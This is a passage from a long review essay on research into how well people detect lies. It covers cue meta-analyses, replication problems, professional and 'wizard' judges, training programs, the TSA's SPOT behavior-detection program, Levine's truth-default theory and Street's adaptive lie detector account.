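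Participants with more accurate beliefs rated true statements as slightly more credible (r = .136), but their ratings of false statements were no different (r = .009). When participants had to answer "truthful" or "deceptive", the correlation between accurate beliefs and correct judgments was .119 for true statements and −.029 for lies. The paper's abstract reports the first of these as an association, although it falls just short of statistical significance. Even the correlation of .136 accounts for less than 2% of the variation between people, so it is of little practical use. Whether participants saw a video, heard the sound or read a transcript made no reliable difference.

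This is roughly what one would expect if weak cues are the main problem. But participants' beliefs were so inaccurate that the study can't show how well someone with expert knowledge would do. The highest score was 12 out of 17.

### Lies with something at stake

Critics reasonably object that a student who lies about a film because an experimenter asked her to has no reason to feel guilty or afraid, so her behavior may reveal nothing. Frank and Ekman, who ran the experiment with the $50 and the cold metal chair, argued that high stakes produce strong emotions that give the liar away through the face and voice. If so, the low averages come from trivial lies and are weak evidence about a murder suspect.

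In *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, Hartwig and Bond (2014) tested critics' claim that cues predict lying better in realistic settings. They gathered 144 samples, covering 26,866 messages, in which researchers had tried to predict lying from at least two cues together. The multiple correlation, which measures how well the combined cues predict lying, averaged .52.

Senders' motivation hardly changed how well their lies could be predicted from their behavior. The figure was .54 for senders with no special motivation, .48 for moderately motivated senders, and .55 for highly motivated senders, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Lies that came with strong emotion were no easier to predict (.55, compared with .51), and neither were lies told face to face or by people who weren't students. All of the highly motivated lies came from real situations, mostly criminal investigations,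 with a few false allegations of sexual abuse.

Only 16 of the 144 samples in the 2014 analysis were in the highly motivated group, so it can't rule out a modest advantage. Its result also fits poorly with DePaulo and colleagues' finding that individual cues were more pronounced when people were motivated to succeed, particularly when their identity was at stake and not just money. The psychologists Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke have suggested that serious lies produce different cues, which could reconcile the two findings if the different cues don't make lies easier to detect overall. The 2014 analysis didn't examine which cues appeared in which samples.

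Hartwig and Bond's explanation is that pressure affects honest people too, so high stakes might make everyone more emotional without widening the gap between liars and truth tellers. This agrees with the judgment experiments, in which motivated senders on silent video looked less honest whether or not they were lying.

The critics are right that laboratory lies differ from serious ones in many ways, but they lack good evidence that those differences make serious lies easier to see. Anyone defending demeanor evidence in court would need to show this, and pointing out that the experiments are artificial isn't enough.

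The 2014 analysis is also more encouraging than the earlier ones. Hartwig and Bond estimated that the formulas would correctly classify about 68% of new lies and truths. They allowed for the fact that a formula fits the statements used to build it better than new ones, because it also picks up chance patterns in the original statements. The estimate is well above the 54% that people average, which suggests that combinations of cues contain information people fail to use.

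Even so, a juror couldn't copy the method. The researcher chooses the weights for the cues after learning which statements in a large set, all made in similar circumstances, are lies, whereas a juror has one witness and doesn't know whether that witness is lying. The 68% is also an estimate from a statistical correction, and it applies only if new statements resemble the old ones.

### Findings that don't repeat

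Levine thinks that assumption usually fails, and he points to a discrepancy between single studies and pooled results. In the typical study in the 2014 analysis, the strongest cue had a correlation of .43 with lying, equivalent to a d of about 0.95. Yet no cue in the 2003 meta-analysis comes close to that when researchers pool its results across many studies. Almost every study finds a good cue, but other studies find a different one, or find that the same cue points in the opposite direction.

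An unusually careful 1985 experiment by deTurck and Miller, which controlled for arousal unrelated to lying, found six cues that distinguished liars from truth tellers, with d values from 0.72 to 1.18. They included pauses, delays before answering, hand gestures and message length. A 2003 analysis that pooled many studies found effects close to zero for these four.

Pooled effect sizes have also shrunk. A 1981 meta-analysis reported a d of 2.26 for pitch and 1.49 for pupil dilation, but a 2003 meta-analysis found 0.21 and 0.39. Levine also found that the most studied cues tend to have the smallest effects. For example, a small 2007 meta-analysis of hand movements reported a d of 0.38 from five studies with 308 people, while the 2003 meta-analysis had found 0.00 from 29 studies with 951 people. Stel and van Dijk's reply about distrust and intuition depended partly on the claim that liars move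 their hands less, which the larger body of evidence does not support.

Luck explains some of the disagreement. If coders measured ten cues unrelated to lying or to one another in a study of 64 senders (about the average in the 2014 collection), the strongest cue would typically have a correlation of about .23 with lying by chance. That is around half of the .43 that real studies report for their best cue. If researchers report the strongest cue from such a study as a discovery, the next study will probably fail to find it.

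Timothy Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, argues that small samples, few estimates for each cue and selective publication may together have greatly inflated many of the reported effects. He used Monte Carlo simulations to generate large numbers of imaginary studies from assumptions he set, so that he could compare the effects the studies appeared to find with the true effects.

Suppose a cue has a true d of 0.10, and a researcher compares 32 liars with 32 truth tellers. The result will be statistically significant by the usual standard only if the observed d is about 0.50 or more in either direction, which will happen in roughly 6% of such studies. If journals published only the significant results, the published effects would be at least five times as large as the true one, and about one in eight would be in the wrong direction.

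Luke concludes that researchers can't determine from the present literature "whether any given effect is real or a false positive." Even the eight well-studied cues that survived may have done so partly because of what researchers chose to measure and report.

Some evidence counts against such a bleak view, at least for combinations of cues. In the 2014 analysis, lies were no more predictable in published studies than in unpublished ones, and they weren't reliably more predictable in small samples than in large ones. When selective publication is severe, small samples tend to give stronger results. These checks don't settle the matter for single cues, because a researcher can leave disappointing cues out of an unpublished thesis as easily as out of a journal article. But the claim that liars give slightly fewer details, which is based on 24 studies, is surely better supported than a large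 effect found in one or two.

In 2012, ten Brinke and her colleagues studied people who appealed on television for the return of a missing relative, some of whom had murdered that relative. Four signs together (a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words, and tentative phrases such as "I guess") predicted who was telling the truth with 90% accuracy. According to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, she later tested the same signs on a new set of appeals. Some of the signs appeared again and others didn't, and overall they did no better than chance.

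The result is a serious problem for the low-stakes objection. These liars faced a murder charge and performed a strong emotion they presumably didn't feel on national television. If high stakes reliably produced a particular kind of leakage, it should have shown up twice here. Each appeal may still have contained signs of lying peculiar to that person, but a viewer couldn't know in advance what they were.

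### Senders who look honest whether or not they are

Differences between people may be the main reason that cues don't carry over from one set of senders to another. The clearest measurements come from the recordings used in the 2005 training experiment by Levine and his colleagues. Two senders each told four truths and four lies, and coders scored the recordings for eight cues. Four of the cues differed between truths and lies, with d values between 0.20 and 0.35, all in the opposite direction from what earlier research predicted. The two senders differed from each other on seven of the eight cues, with d values between 0.41 and 2.72.

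Two senders are far too few to establish how large such differences usually are, but they show how a judge can make a mistake. A judge who compares a nervous, halting sender with a calm, fluent one will notice a big difference, but nearly all of it may come from how the two people differ in general rather than from whether either is lying.

Levine argues that listeners react to the sender's demeanor as a whole rather than adding up gaze, pitch and pauses one by one, and he cites experiments that he and his colleagues published in 2011. This would explain why, in the 2008 analysis of judges and senders, some people seemed honest and others dishonest whether or not they were lying.

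Appearance, as well as behavior, affects whether people are believed. In Hartwig and Bond's 2011 data, judges were less likely to see deception in attractive people (r = −.25) and in people with childlike faces (r = −.37, from 14 samples with 1,441 people). A round face and large eyes stay the same from one sentence to the next, so they can't reveal which of a person's statements are lies. They could help judges only if people with such faces lied less in general. The few data on attractiveness show almost no relationship with lying (r = −.02).

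Comparing a person's behavior with her own behavior a few minutes earlier removes the effect of her face and habitual mannerisms, but behavior also changes for reasons unrelated to lying. In the 2005 recordings, the same sender's behavior varied from one truth to the next, and from one lie to the next, on four of the eight cues. Those differences ranged from 0.41 to 0.84, all larger than the differences between truths and lies. A witness who suddenly starts to hesitate may only have reached a part of the story that is harder to tell.

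## Professionals, gifted judges and training

Police officers, judges and psychologists hear more lies at work than the students who take part in a typical experiment do. Someone who has questioned suspects for twenty years might have learned to notice signs that other people miss, or to recognize when a calm person is lying. Researchers have tested this by running the standard experiment with professionals.

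*Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) pooled 108 studies of 16,537 people. Professionals were right 55.51% of the time on average and lay people 54.22%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Across 13 samples, people with more experience were if anything slightly less accurate (r = −.08). Education made almost no difference (r = .03), although only four samples measured it.

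Those averages come partly from different experiments, so the professionals may have judged easier or harder clips than other people did. Bond and DePaulo avoided this problem by finding 19 studies in which experts and other people judged the same statements. In 20 comparisons, the experts did slightly worse (d = −0.03), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.105 to 0.055. On a test of 16 statements, luck alone gives judges' scores a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so even the top of that interval would give experts an advantage of less than one point.

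The main weakness of this comparison is that the expert group is so mixed. Bond and DePaulo defined experts as people whose occupations expose them to lies, including interrogators, customs officials, job interviewers, auditors and criminals. If people in one of these occupations were skilled at detecting lies, the group's average might not show it.

Professionals don't seem to do better with children. Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults' Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance*, which summarizes the 2017 version of Gongola's meta-analysis, describes both professionals and lay adults as generally no better than chance. Parole decisions provide some indirect evidence. According to *The truth about lies* (2010), psychopaths lie a great deal and often reoffend, yet they are more than twice as likely as other prisoners to get parole after an interview. This only suggests that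 experienced interviewers can be charmed, because parole boards consider more than whether a prisoner seems sincere.

Aamodt and Custer defended the professionals by arguing that, in real cases, people often catch a lie because the story makes no sense, contradicts an earlier statement or leaves the question unanswered. A detective watching a one-minute clip of a stranger has little chance to notice such problems. This is a good defense of detectives' skill as investigators, but it gives no reason to trust their impression of a suspect's manner.

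### More suspicion, more confidence

Experience may make people more suspicious without making them better judges. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2002 analysis in which Christian Meissner and Saul Kassin measured the ability to tell lies from truths separately from bias toward either judgment. Four samples compared people by experience and two by training. Neither experience nor training improved the ability to tell lies from truths, but both were associated with a greater readiness to call people liars, which Meissner and Kassin named investigator bias.

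Suppose a police officer has average ability to tell lies from truths (a d′ of 0.24) but believes only 45% of truths instead of the usual 61%. He would catch about 64% of lies instead of 48%, but he would also disbelieve 55% of honest people instead of 39%. His overall accuracy would still be about 55%. He could easily take the extra liars he caught as proof of his skill, especially if he seldom found out which of the other people had been honest.

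The evidence for this bias is thin. It comes from six samples, and other researchers, including Steven McCornack and Timothy Levine in 1990, have found no such shift. When experts and other people judged the same statements in Bond and DePaulo's collection, the experts called 54.09% of them true and the others 55.74%, a difference that could be chance. The gap was larger in averages across all the experiments, at 52.28% against 55.69%. Bond and DePaulo point out that the experts rarely judged their peers, while students often judged other students. Some of the experts' skepticism may therefore come from whom they were judging. The finding that professionals are no better than other people at telling truths from lies is much more certain than the finding that they are more suspicious.

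A judge's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Aamodt and Custer found no reliable relationship between the two, and a 1997 meta-analysis by DePaulo and her colleagues put the correlation at .04. At that correlation, the more confident of two judges would be the more accurate one about 51% of the time.

Training can raise confidence while lowering accuracy. In a 1999 experiment, Kassin and Christina Fong taught students to spot liars with the Reid Technique, a method of interviewing and interrogating suspects that is popular in the United States. The trained students were more confident than untrained ones and gave more reasons for their judgments, but were right less often.

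### Secret Service agents and "wizards"

The best-known evidence that members of one occupation judge sincerity unusually well comes from a 1991 experiment by Paul Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan. They showed 509 people videos of ten women who each said she was enjoying a pleasant nature film, though half were watching a gruesome one. Judges, psychiatrists, robbery investigators, polygraph examiners and students all scored close to chance, but 34 agents of the US Secret Service averaged 64%.

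Lucky guessing can't easily explain this, because the agents made 340 judgments between them, and guessing that many times would usually produce a score within about three points of 50%. But all the judgments concerned the same ten women, and people differ a great deal in how honest they look. The agents may have been good at judging these women, or lies about feelings, but not smugglers or fraudsters. A result of 64% is also only just above the range that Bond and DePaulo's data imply for most experiments, so a few like it should turn up among several hundred groups. *The truth about lies* presents three experiments in which professionals beat chance, including this one, as exceptions to the usual pattern.

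O'Sullivan and Ekman then searched for gifted individuals. The Los Angeles Times (October 2004) reported that they had screened 13,000 people and found 14 "ultimate experts". Payne, in *TEST OF TRUTH If sleeping dogs lie, wizards will spot it*, reports 31 "wizards", a broader group. The volunteers, who included lawyers, police officers and therapists, took up to three video tests, in which people talked about topics such as whether they had stolen $50. Experts had to score at least 80% on two of the three tests.

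In 2007 Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal replied that chance could explain the 29 wizards in O'Sullivan and Ekman's published account. Their argument builds on the fact that some people in any large group will score well on a short test by luck. For example, someone who guesses on a test of ten statements has about a 1.1% chance of scoring 90% or more, because 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns of right and wrong answers have at least nine right.

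Suppose 13,000 people take one such test, and everyone who gets at least nine right takes two more of the same length. The table shows how many would do well if everyone had the same ability.

| | Everyone guesses (50%) | Everyone is average (54%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 9 right on the first test | 140 | 261 |
| Also at least 8 right on one or both of the other tests | 15 | 44 |
| Also at least 8 right on both of the other tests | 0.4 | 2 |

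So a search like this could turn up about 30 wizards in a population with no gifted people in it. The 14 "ultimate experts" are harder to explain by chance, because O'Sullivan used that name only for people who did well on all three tests, and this simple model predicts about two at most. She also found no experts among college students, although she and her colleagues had tested thousands. If the results were due only to luck, students should have qualified at the same rate as everyone else. Both points depend on who went on to the later tests and under what conditions, so these figures can't settle the argument.

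Retesting high scorers is a better check. In *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008), Gary Bond showed students and law enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons, then retested the best judges. He identified two experts, both correctional officers at the Bureau of Indian Affairs, who scored over 80% in the first round and about 90% in the second.

This is the best evidence that a few gifted judges exist, though it concerns two people who worked with offenders and were judging offenders. Most people's scores are less stable. In *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009), university students judged clips in two sessions a week apart. Those who did well with children's yes-or-no answers in one session tended to do well in the other, but students' scores for adults' true and invented accounts were not reliably related across the two sessions.

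Even if some people are exceptionally good at spotting liars, a court or an employer could identify them only by testing them carefully and repeatedly. Their reputation among colleagues isn't enough, since it may be based on a few memorable successes, and their confidence is almost no evidence of accuracy.

### Police officers judging real suspects

In 2004, Samantha Mann, Aldert Vrij and Ray Bull published one of the most realistic tests of how well police officers detect lies. They took clips from recorded police interviews with 14 suspects in serious cases such as murder, rape and arson, choosing passages in which other evidence established whether the suspect was lying. They then showed the clips to 99 police officers in Kent, England.

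The officers were right about 65% of the time, catching 66% of the lies and believing 64% of the truths. They therefore showed neither the usual truth bias nor a strong bias toward answering "lie". These figures give a d′ of about 0.77, roughly three times the average in Bond and DePaulo's data. The result is more impressive because the officers were not specially selected.

But no lay people judged the same clips. The officers may have drawn on their experience with suspects, or these lies may have been so easy to detect that lay people would have done as well. The lies had to be provable, which could have made them easier to detect, since a suspect facing strong evidence may have trouble inventing a good story. And 14 suspects are not many when some people are so much easier to read than others.

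*The truth about lies* describes another experiment, in which Vrij and Mann showed police officers clips of people making public appeals about missing relatives, some of whom were lying. The officers did no better than chance. In both experiments, police officers judged serious lies, so neither high stakes nor police experience can be enough to produce 65% accuracy.

In the 2004 study, officers who said they relied on the suspect's story tended to be more accurate, and those who mentioned gaze or fidgeting less accurate. Officers who reported more experience of interviewing suspects also did somewhat better, which conflicts with the pooled evidence on experience. Officers' confidence was again unrelated to their accuracy. A commentary in The Psychologist praised later work by Vrij, Mann and colleagues with Kent Police as harder than experiments on students but crucial for helping law enforcement.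 However, researchers would also have to test ordinary people on the same recordings to show that officers have a special skill.

### What training adds

Training may help people detect lies even if experience doesn't. Hauch and colleagues pooled 30 studies, with 3,614 participants in total, that compared how well trained and untrained groups judged truths and lies. On average, training improved accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. The typical test had about 20 statements, so if chance accounts for most of the spread in scores, this is a gain of about four percentage points, from perhaps 54% to 58%.

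Of the 30 studies, 17 found that training reliably improved accuracy and two found that it reliably reduced it. Only 11 scored lies and truths separately. In those, training raised accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations and accuracy on truths by 0.06, an increase that could be due to chance.

The content of the training made a considerable difference.

| What trainees learned | Studies | Gain in accuracy (standard deviations) |
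|---|---|---|
| Whether each of their judgments was right | 4 | 0.19 |
| Nonverbal and vocal cues | 10 | 0.28 |
| A combination of approaches | 9 | 0.34 |
| Cues in what the speaker says | 7 | 0.65 |

People trained to judge content looked for features such as a logical structure, plenty of detail and reported conversation. Their larger gain is to be expected, because cues in a person's manner are so weak. In a separate comparison, training in vocal cues alone had no measurable effect (0.03).

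The small effect of feedback helps explain why years on the job seem to add so little. Without one unusually successful study, the gain from feedback falls to 0.06, which could be due to chance. Participants in the feedback studies learned after each judgment whether they had been right, which police officers and judges often don't. Hauch and colleagues suggest that feedback failed because it didn't tell people what they had done wrong.

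The advantage of content training is less secure than the table suggests. Most of those programs taught signs of truthfulness, while the other programs taught signs of lying, so the studies can't fully separate the effect of content cues from the effect of looking for truth rather than lies. What people are taught to look for clearly affects their judgments. In a 2009 experiment, Jaume Masip and colleagues taught people useless cues, and participants became readier to say "lie" if the cues were presented as signs of deception and "true" if they were presented as signs of honesty.

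Bias can't explain all the improvement, however. In four studies that taught people to recognize truths, accuracy rose by 0.78 standard deviations on truths and by 0.25 on lies. If the trainees had only become more trusting, they would have caught fewer lies. But four studies are a small basis for a training policy.

The gains from training also call for caution for other reasons. They averaged 0.37 in published studies and 0.20 in unpublished ones. Students were the judges in about 86% of the studies, and police or parole officers in about 10%. Sessions of 20 minutes or less had no effect, while longer ones did, and Hauch and colleagues recommend at least an hour. They also call for later follow-up tests, since an improvement right after training may not last.

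Earlier reviews reported larger gains of 0.41 and 0.50, partly because they counted the same untrained group several times when a study had more than one trained group. The review that found 0.50 also missed 13 studies in which the average gain was 0.08. Matsumoto (2012) cites another review, of nine studies, as showing much greater improvement. The larger collection of studies doesn't support such an optimistic view, and his article appears on the website of Humintell, a company that sells such training.

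Training in microexpressions, the very brief facial expressions that Ekman and Friesen thought most observers miss, has also done poorly in a direct test. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to a commercial program developed by Ekman, to bogus training or to no training. The people who had learned to recognize microexpressions were no better than the others at judging sincerity in five videos. With about 30 people in each group and five judgments per person, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few percentage points, but it does count against any claim that the program turns ordinary people into skilled lie detectors.

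### Behavior detection at US airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) put ideas like these into practice on a very large scale. In 2007 it began deploying specialist officers under a program called SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques). The officers watched people in security lines and gave them points for signs of stress, fear or deception, such as exaggerated yawning, frequent throat clearing, rapid blinking and avoiding eye contact. A passenger with enough points got extra screening and questions, and a higher score could lead to a referral to the police.

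By 2013 the TSA had spent about $900 million on SPOT. That November the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded that the available evidence did not show that behavioral signs could identify people who posed a risk to aviation. It based this conclusion partly on meta-analyses of lie detection. It also found that some officers referred passengers far more often than others. The GAO recommended that the TSA limit future funding until it had scientific evidence that the signs worked.

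The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA, disagreed, citing its own 2011 study in which SPOT picked out more high-risk travelers than random selection did. The GAO replied that the study's design and data were too weak to show that the program was effective. The study also counted people with false documents or prohibited items as high-risk, so even a sound result would not have shown that officers could recognize a terrorist.

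Attackers are so rare that even excellent officers would mostly stop innocent people. If 10 passengers in a million planned an attack, and officers flagged 90% of them and only 1% of everyone else, they would flag 9 attackers and about 10,000 other people. Only about one flagged passenger in 1,100 would be an attacker. No experiment on reading demeanor has come close to those detection and false-alarm rates. A program could still be worthwhile if the extra screening cost little and caught attackers that other checks missed, but the TSA would have to show that it did.

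The TSA later cut its list of signs to 36. In 2017 the GAO examined the 178 sources the agency had cited for the new list and found that 98% of them provided no valid evidence for those signs. The TSA had no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 signs. The agency did have some of the contrary research. The documents that the American Civil Liberties Union has published online include a copy of Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis stamped with a TSA document number.

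SPOT no longer exists as a separate program. In 2016 the TSA began moving its behavior detection officers into the ordinary screening workforce, where they could still use their training while checking passengers and bags.

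## Truth-default theory and its critics

Timothy Levine thinks that because most of what people say is honest, a listener who believes it will usually be right, while one who keeps looking for lies will mostly suspect honest people. The behavior detection officers at US airports faced a more extreme version of this problem. They were looking for a handful of attackers among millions of ordinary travelers, so almost everyone they stopped was bound to be harmless. *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (Levine, 2014) develops this idea into a general theory of when people lie, when others believe them and how lies come to light. The theory has 14 propositions and 13 "modules", Levine's term for the smaller theories and findings within it.

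### From belief to suspicion

Levine's central claim is that when nobody has raised the subject of lying, it never occurs to listeners to ask whether the speaker is honest. He calls this passive state the truth-default. It differs from truth bias, which he measures as the share of statements that people judge true. Asking participants "lie or truth?" makes them think about lying, so Levine expects people to believe a much larger share of statements in ordinary life than the roughly 57% that judges believed in Bond and DePaulo's data.

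A trigger, meaning an event that makes the listener suspicious, can end the truth-default. Levine's examples are an apparent motive to lie, a dishonest-looking manner, a story that contradicts itself, a conflict with something the listener knows, and a warning from someone else. He says the list is not complete.

Suppose an employee tells her manager that she missed a meeting because her train was late, and he believes her without question. That afternoon, a colleague who took the same line mentions an easy journey. If this is enough to cross Levine's first threshold, the manager becomes suspicious. He no longer takes her word, but he hasn't decided that she lied. He may check the train times. If they show no delay, he may cross a second, higher threshold and conclude that she lied. If they show a long delay, he actively judges her honest. If he finds nothing either way, he may stay suspicious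 for a while, but Levine expects him to gradually return to believing her.

Levine argues that presuming honesty serves people well, because humans survive by cooperating and cooperation would be very slow if listeners had to check every statement. In *When to believe lies*, Levine asks readers to imagine a world where nobody could presume honesty, and thinks uncertainty would slow its people down. Some evolutionary theorists expect a species that learned to lie to have learned to detect lies as well. Levine thinks deterrence is a more efficient solution. Parents, religions and legal systems discourage lying, which leaves fewer lies to detect.

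Levine's argument is mostly about how often a trusting listener is right, but the harm done by mistakes matters too. If one statement in ten is a lie and the listener has no idea which, believing everything is better than doubting everything only if being fooled does less than nine times as much harm as doubting an honest person. That is probably true of excuses about late trains, but less obviously true of investment advice.

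Jurors meet several triggers for suspicion before any witness speaks. The defendant has an obvious motive to lie, and each side's lawyer may warn jurors about the other side's witnesses. In three experiments that Levine, Rachel Kim and Pete Blair published in 2010, people almost always believed confessions but more often doubted denials, presumably because hardly anyone gains by confessing falsely. This reaction is sensible, but innocent people also deny accusations, so a motive that every defendant shares can make jurors think about honesty without helping them tell which defendants are lying.

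Defense lawyer Targow (2020) used the theory in a murder appeal before the Supreme Court of California, attaching Levine's paper to *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief*. The trial court had not let the defense give its opening statement until the prosecution had presented its case. Targow argued that the jurors therefore heard the cross-examination of an important witness without the context they needed to doubt her answers. Levine thinks people judge better when they can compare a statement with its context. But his paper reports no experiments with juries or opening statements, so it only indirectly supports the claim that the order of speeches changed the verdict.

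### Whether people think about lying unprompted

The most direct evidence for a passive default comes from work by David Clare and Levine. Participants heard true and false statements, some plausible and some implausible, either face to face or on video. Some participants listed their thoughts before being asked about honesty. Others judged the speaker's honesty first, which prompted them to consider lying. Fewer than 5% of the unprompted participants mentioned honesty or deception.

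This is what we would expect if people had a truth-default, but people don't write down every thought they have. A listener might briefly doubt a statement, decide it was fine and then list only thoughts about its subject. Someone who had worked out that the speaker was probably honest would also have little reason to mention it.

The finding is also a little hard to reconcile with the triggers. An implausible story should make some people suspicious, yet very few reported any suspicion. Perhaps the stories weren't implausible enough to cross the first threshold, but Levine gives no way to tell in advance how implausible a story must be to cross it.

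When experimenters make people suspicious, truth bias falls. Suspicious judges catch more lies but also disbelieve more honest people, so their overall accuracy stays about the same. But Levine reports on his website, in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, that participants in his first lie-detection experiment still leaned toward "true" when he had made them highly suspicious, and that he has never found the opposite bias in his own data.

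### A few people tell most of the lies

Believing others is usually right only if most people are usually honest. In a nationally representative survey reported in 2010, Kim Serota, Levine and Franklin Boster asked 1,000 people how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The most common answer was none. Most people reported few lies, and a small number of prolific liars accounted for most of the lies reported.

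The average number of lies per person doesn't show this pattern. If nine people tell no lies on a given day and a tenth tells ten, the average is one lie each, even though no one told exactly one.

Researchers have since found the same lopsided pattern in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and among US high school students. *What's New with Tim (Jan. 2025)* (Levine, 2025) lists a further paper covering seven studies from five continents. The pattern is therefore one of the better-replicated findings in this field. However, the surveys rely on people to report their lies honestly and to remember small ones they may have told without much thought. Dishonest reporting and forgetting probably both make lying look rarer than it is. A survey of a single day also can't distinguish a habitual liar from someone having an unusually dishonest day, so in 2022 Serota, Levine and Tony Docan-Morgan tracked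 people's reports over time.

Even if the surveys are accurate, an overall rate of lying is a poor guide to how often a particular speaker lies. The base rate of lies is high for prolific liars but low for almost everyone else. How often people lie also depends on the situation. In experiments by Levine, Kim and Lauren Hamel, people were almost always honest when the truth served their goals, but many lied when it got in the way. Someone who hardly ever lies may have a strong reason to do so as a suspect in a police interview.

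### Accuracy when lies are rare

Judges in the standard experiment classify truths more accurately than lies. Levine and his colleagues call this the veracity effect, and truth bias explains it.

In 2001 Hee Sun Park and Levine turned this into a formula for predicting accuracy at any mixture of lies and truths:

total accuracy = share of truths × accuracy on truths + share of lies × accuracy on lies

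In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges correctly classified an average of 61.34% of truths and 47.55% of lies. If one statement in ten is a lie, a judge with those averages would be right about 60% of the time (0.9 × 61.34% + 0.1 × 47.55%).

The same figures give the share of accusations that are right, which the formula does not. If 100 of 1,000 statements were lies, the judge would accuse the speaker of lying in about 48 of the lies and 348 of the truths. Only about 12% of those 396 accusations would be right.

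| Share of statements that are lies | Average judge's accuracy | Accuracy from believing everything | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.4% | 50% | 55% |
| 10% | 60.0% | 90% | 12% |
| 1% | 61.2% | 99% | 1.2% |

As lies become rarer, the judge gets more answers right without getting better at telling lies from truths, and her accusations become almost useless. When one statement in ten is a lie, believing everyone would raise her accuracy by 30 percentage points, though she would catch no lies. This is the best argument for Levine's view that defaulting to belief is useful. Because the signs of lying are weak, actively judging statements is a poor substitute for trust when most statements are honest.

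The calculation assumes that judges believe the same share of truths and the same share of lies regardless of how many statements are honest. Levine cites several experiments in which accuracy rose in proportion to the share of honest statements. In real life, people who knew that nearly everyone was honest might become more cautious about accusing others. But a judge of average ability (a d′ of 0.24) who believed 90% of truths would still believe about 85% of lies. If one statement in ten were a lie, her overall accuracy would rise to about 82%, but only about 14% of her accusations would be right.

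In *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*, Levine reexamined Bond and DePaulo's data, concentrating on truth bias, the veracity effect and the consequences of studies nearly always using equal numbers of lies and truths. That convention makes 54% a fair summary of how much judges can tell from a stranger's words and manner, but a poor forecast of how often people hold correct beliefs about what others tell them, which depends mainly on what proportion of those people are lying. In most settings, including trials, nobody knows that proportion, so the 12% figure is an illustration, not an estimate of how often jurors are right when they disbelieve someone.

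A high rate of honesty can't explain why judges do slightly better than chance when half the statements are lies. Levine suggests that a few people are transparent, meaning they lie so badly that almost anyone can tell, while everyone else is nearly impossible to read. If judges were always right about 8% of senders and guessed about the rest, they would average 54%. But they would also average 54% if every sender gave off very slight cues. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need many lies and truths from each sender, to see whether the same few people gave themselves away each time.

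### How people discover real lies

Levine also thinks the standard experiment tests people on something they rarely do. In 2002 he, Park and three colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had discovered and explain how they had found out. Only about 2% had relied solely on the liar's words and behavior, and about 11% had combined these with something else. Students more often learned the truth from other people, physical evidence, something they already knew or a confession. They often found out hours, weeks or months after the lie.

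Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, describe a pooled analysis of four such studies, in which 82% of the signs people mentioned were outside information of this kind and 17% were features of the liar's behavior. They also cite a later study that did not find this difference.

The students were recalling lies they had discovered, so the results leave out lies that nobody noticed and may leave out lies that someone correctly read in a friend's face but never confirmed. The wording of the question also matters a great deal. When researchers asked 158 American students about either a lie they had discovered or one they had only suspected, 1% of the first group and 43% of the second cited the liar's behavior. A second study found a smaller gap in the same direction.

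This is consistent with Levine's view, which counts a dishonest-looking manner among the triggers, but it means that demeanor may play a larger part in everyday lie detection than the 2002 survey suggests, by prompting people to look for proof. However, a shifty manner can prompt an investigation of an honest person as easily as of a liar, and nobody checked whether the students' suspicions were correct.

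To rely less on memory, Sánchez and colleagues had 25 Spanish students fill in an online survey over ten weeks whenever they thought they had detected a lie told to them in person. The students reported 67 lies, fewer than three each on average. They had discovered 41 of the lies (61%) without suspecting anything beforehand, which fits the idea that people don't routinely check whether others are lying. Of the 58 signs that exposed those 41 lies, 83% came from outside the liar's behavior, most commonly from physical or documentary evidence.

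The students were suspicious of the other 26 lies and used 44 strategies to check them, such as questioning the speaker. About a third focused on the speaker's behavior and about half on outside information. But of the 19 strategies that students named as the most useful for a particular lie, 14 relied on outside information and only four on behavior. People seem to watch a suspected liar's behavior even though they get better results from checking the facts.

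The Spanish results are less favorable to Levine on how long discovery takes, since the students found 43% of the lies within ten minutes. Perhaps people who recall one past lie tend to choose a memorable one that went undiscovered for a long time, while a running record also includes trivial lies. The exact percentages don't deserve much weight, because the study had 25 students from one university and didn't check whether the 67 statements really were lies.

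Experiments give better evidence that outside information makes people more accurate, because the researcher knows who lied. Across eight experiments by Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw, people who had only the sender's behavior to judge by were right 57% of the time, compared with 75% for those who also had relevant facts about the situation.

An experiment published in 2013 by Charles Bond and colleagues suggests that seeing a speaker can make people worse at judging sincerity. Some judges learned whether the speaker had an incentive to lie or to tell the truth, which in this experiment revealed the answer. Judges with only this information scored 97%. Those who could also see the speaker scored 76%, and those who could see the speaker but knew nothing about the incentives scored 51%. Seeing the speaker led people to disregard the incentive and rely on behavior, which was nearly useless as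 a clue. Real incentives are seldom so conclusive, so the loss of accuracy would usually be smaller.

### Street's adaptive lie detector

The psychologist Chris Street accepts that people usually believe what they hear, but he doesn't think belief is a default. *ALIED* (Street, 2015) proposes that people are adaptive lie detectors who use the best information they have. Some of this information is about the particular statement, such as a confession, a photograph or a lack of detail. The rest is more general, such as the belief that most people are honest or that salespeople often lie. The less people can learn from the statement itself, the more they rely on general knowledge. On this view, truth bias is a reasonable guess by someone who lacks good evidence and knows that most people tell the truth.

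Levine and Street (2024), in *Lie–truth judgments*, a joint comparison of their theories, describe Street's account as Bayesian, meaning that people combine what they expected beforehand with new evidence according to how informative they think it is. Bayes' rule does this with odds:

odds of honesty after the evidence = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if honest ÷ chance of the evidence if lying)

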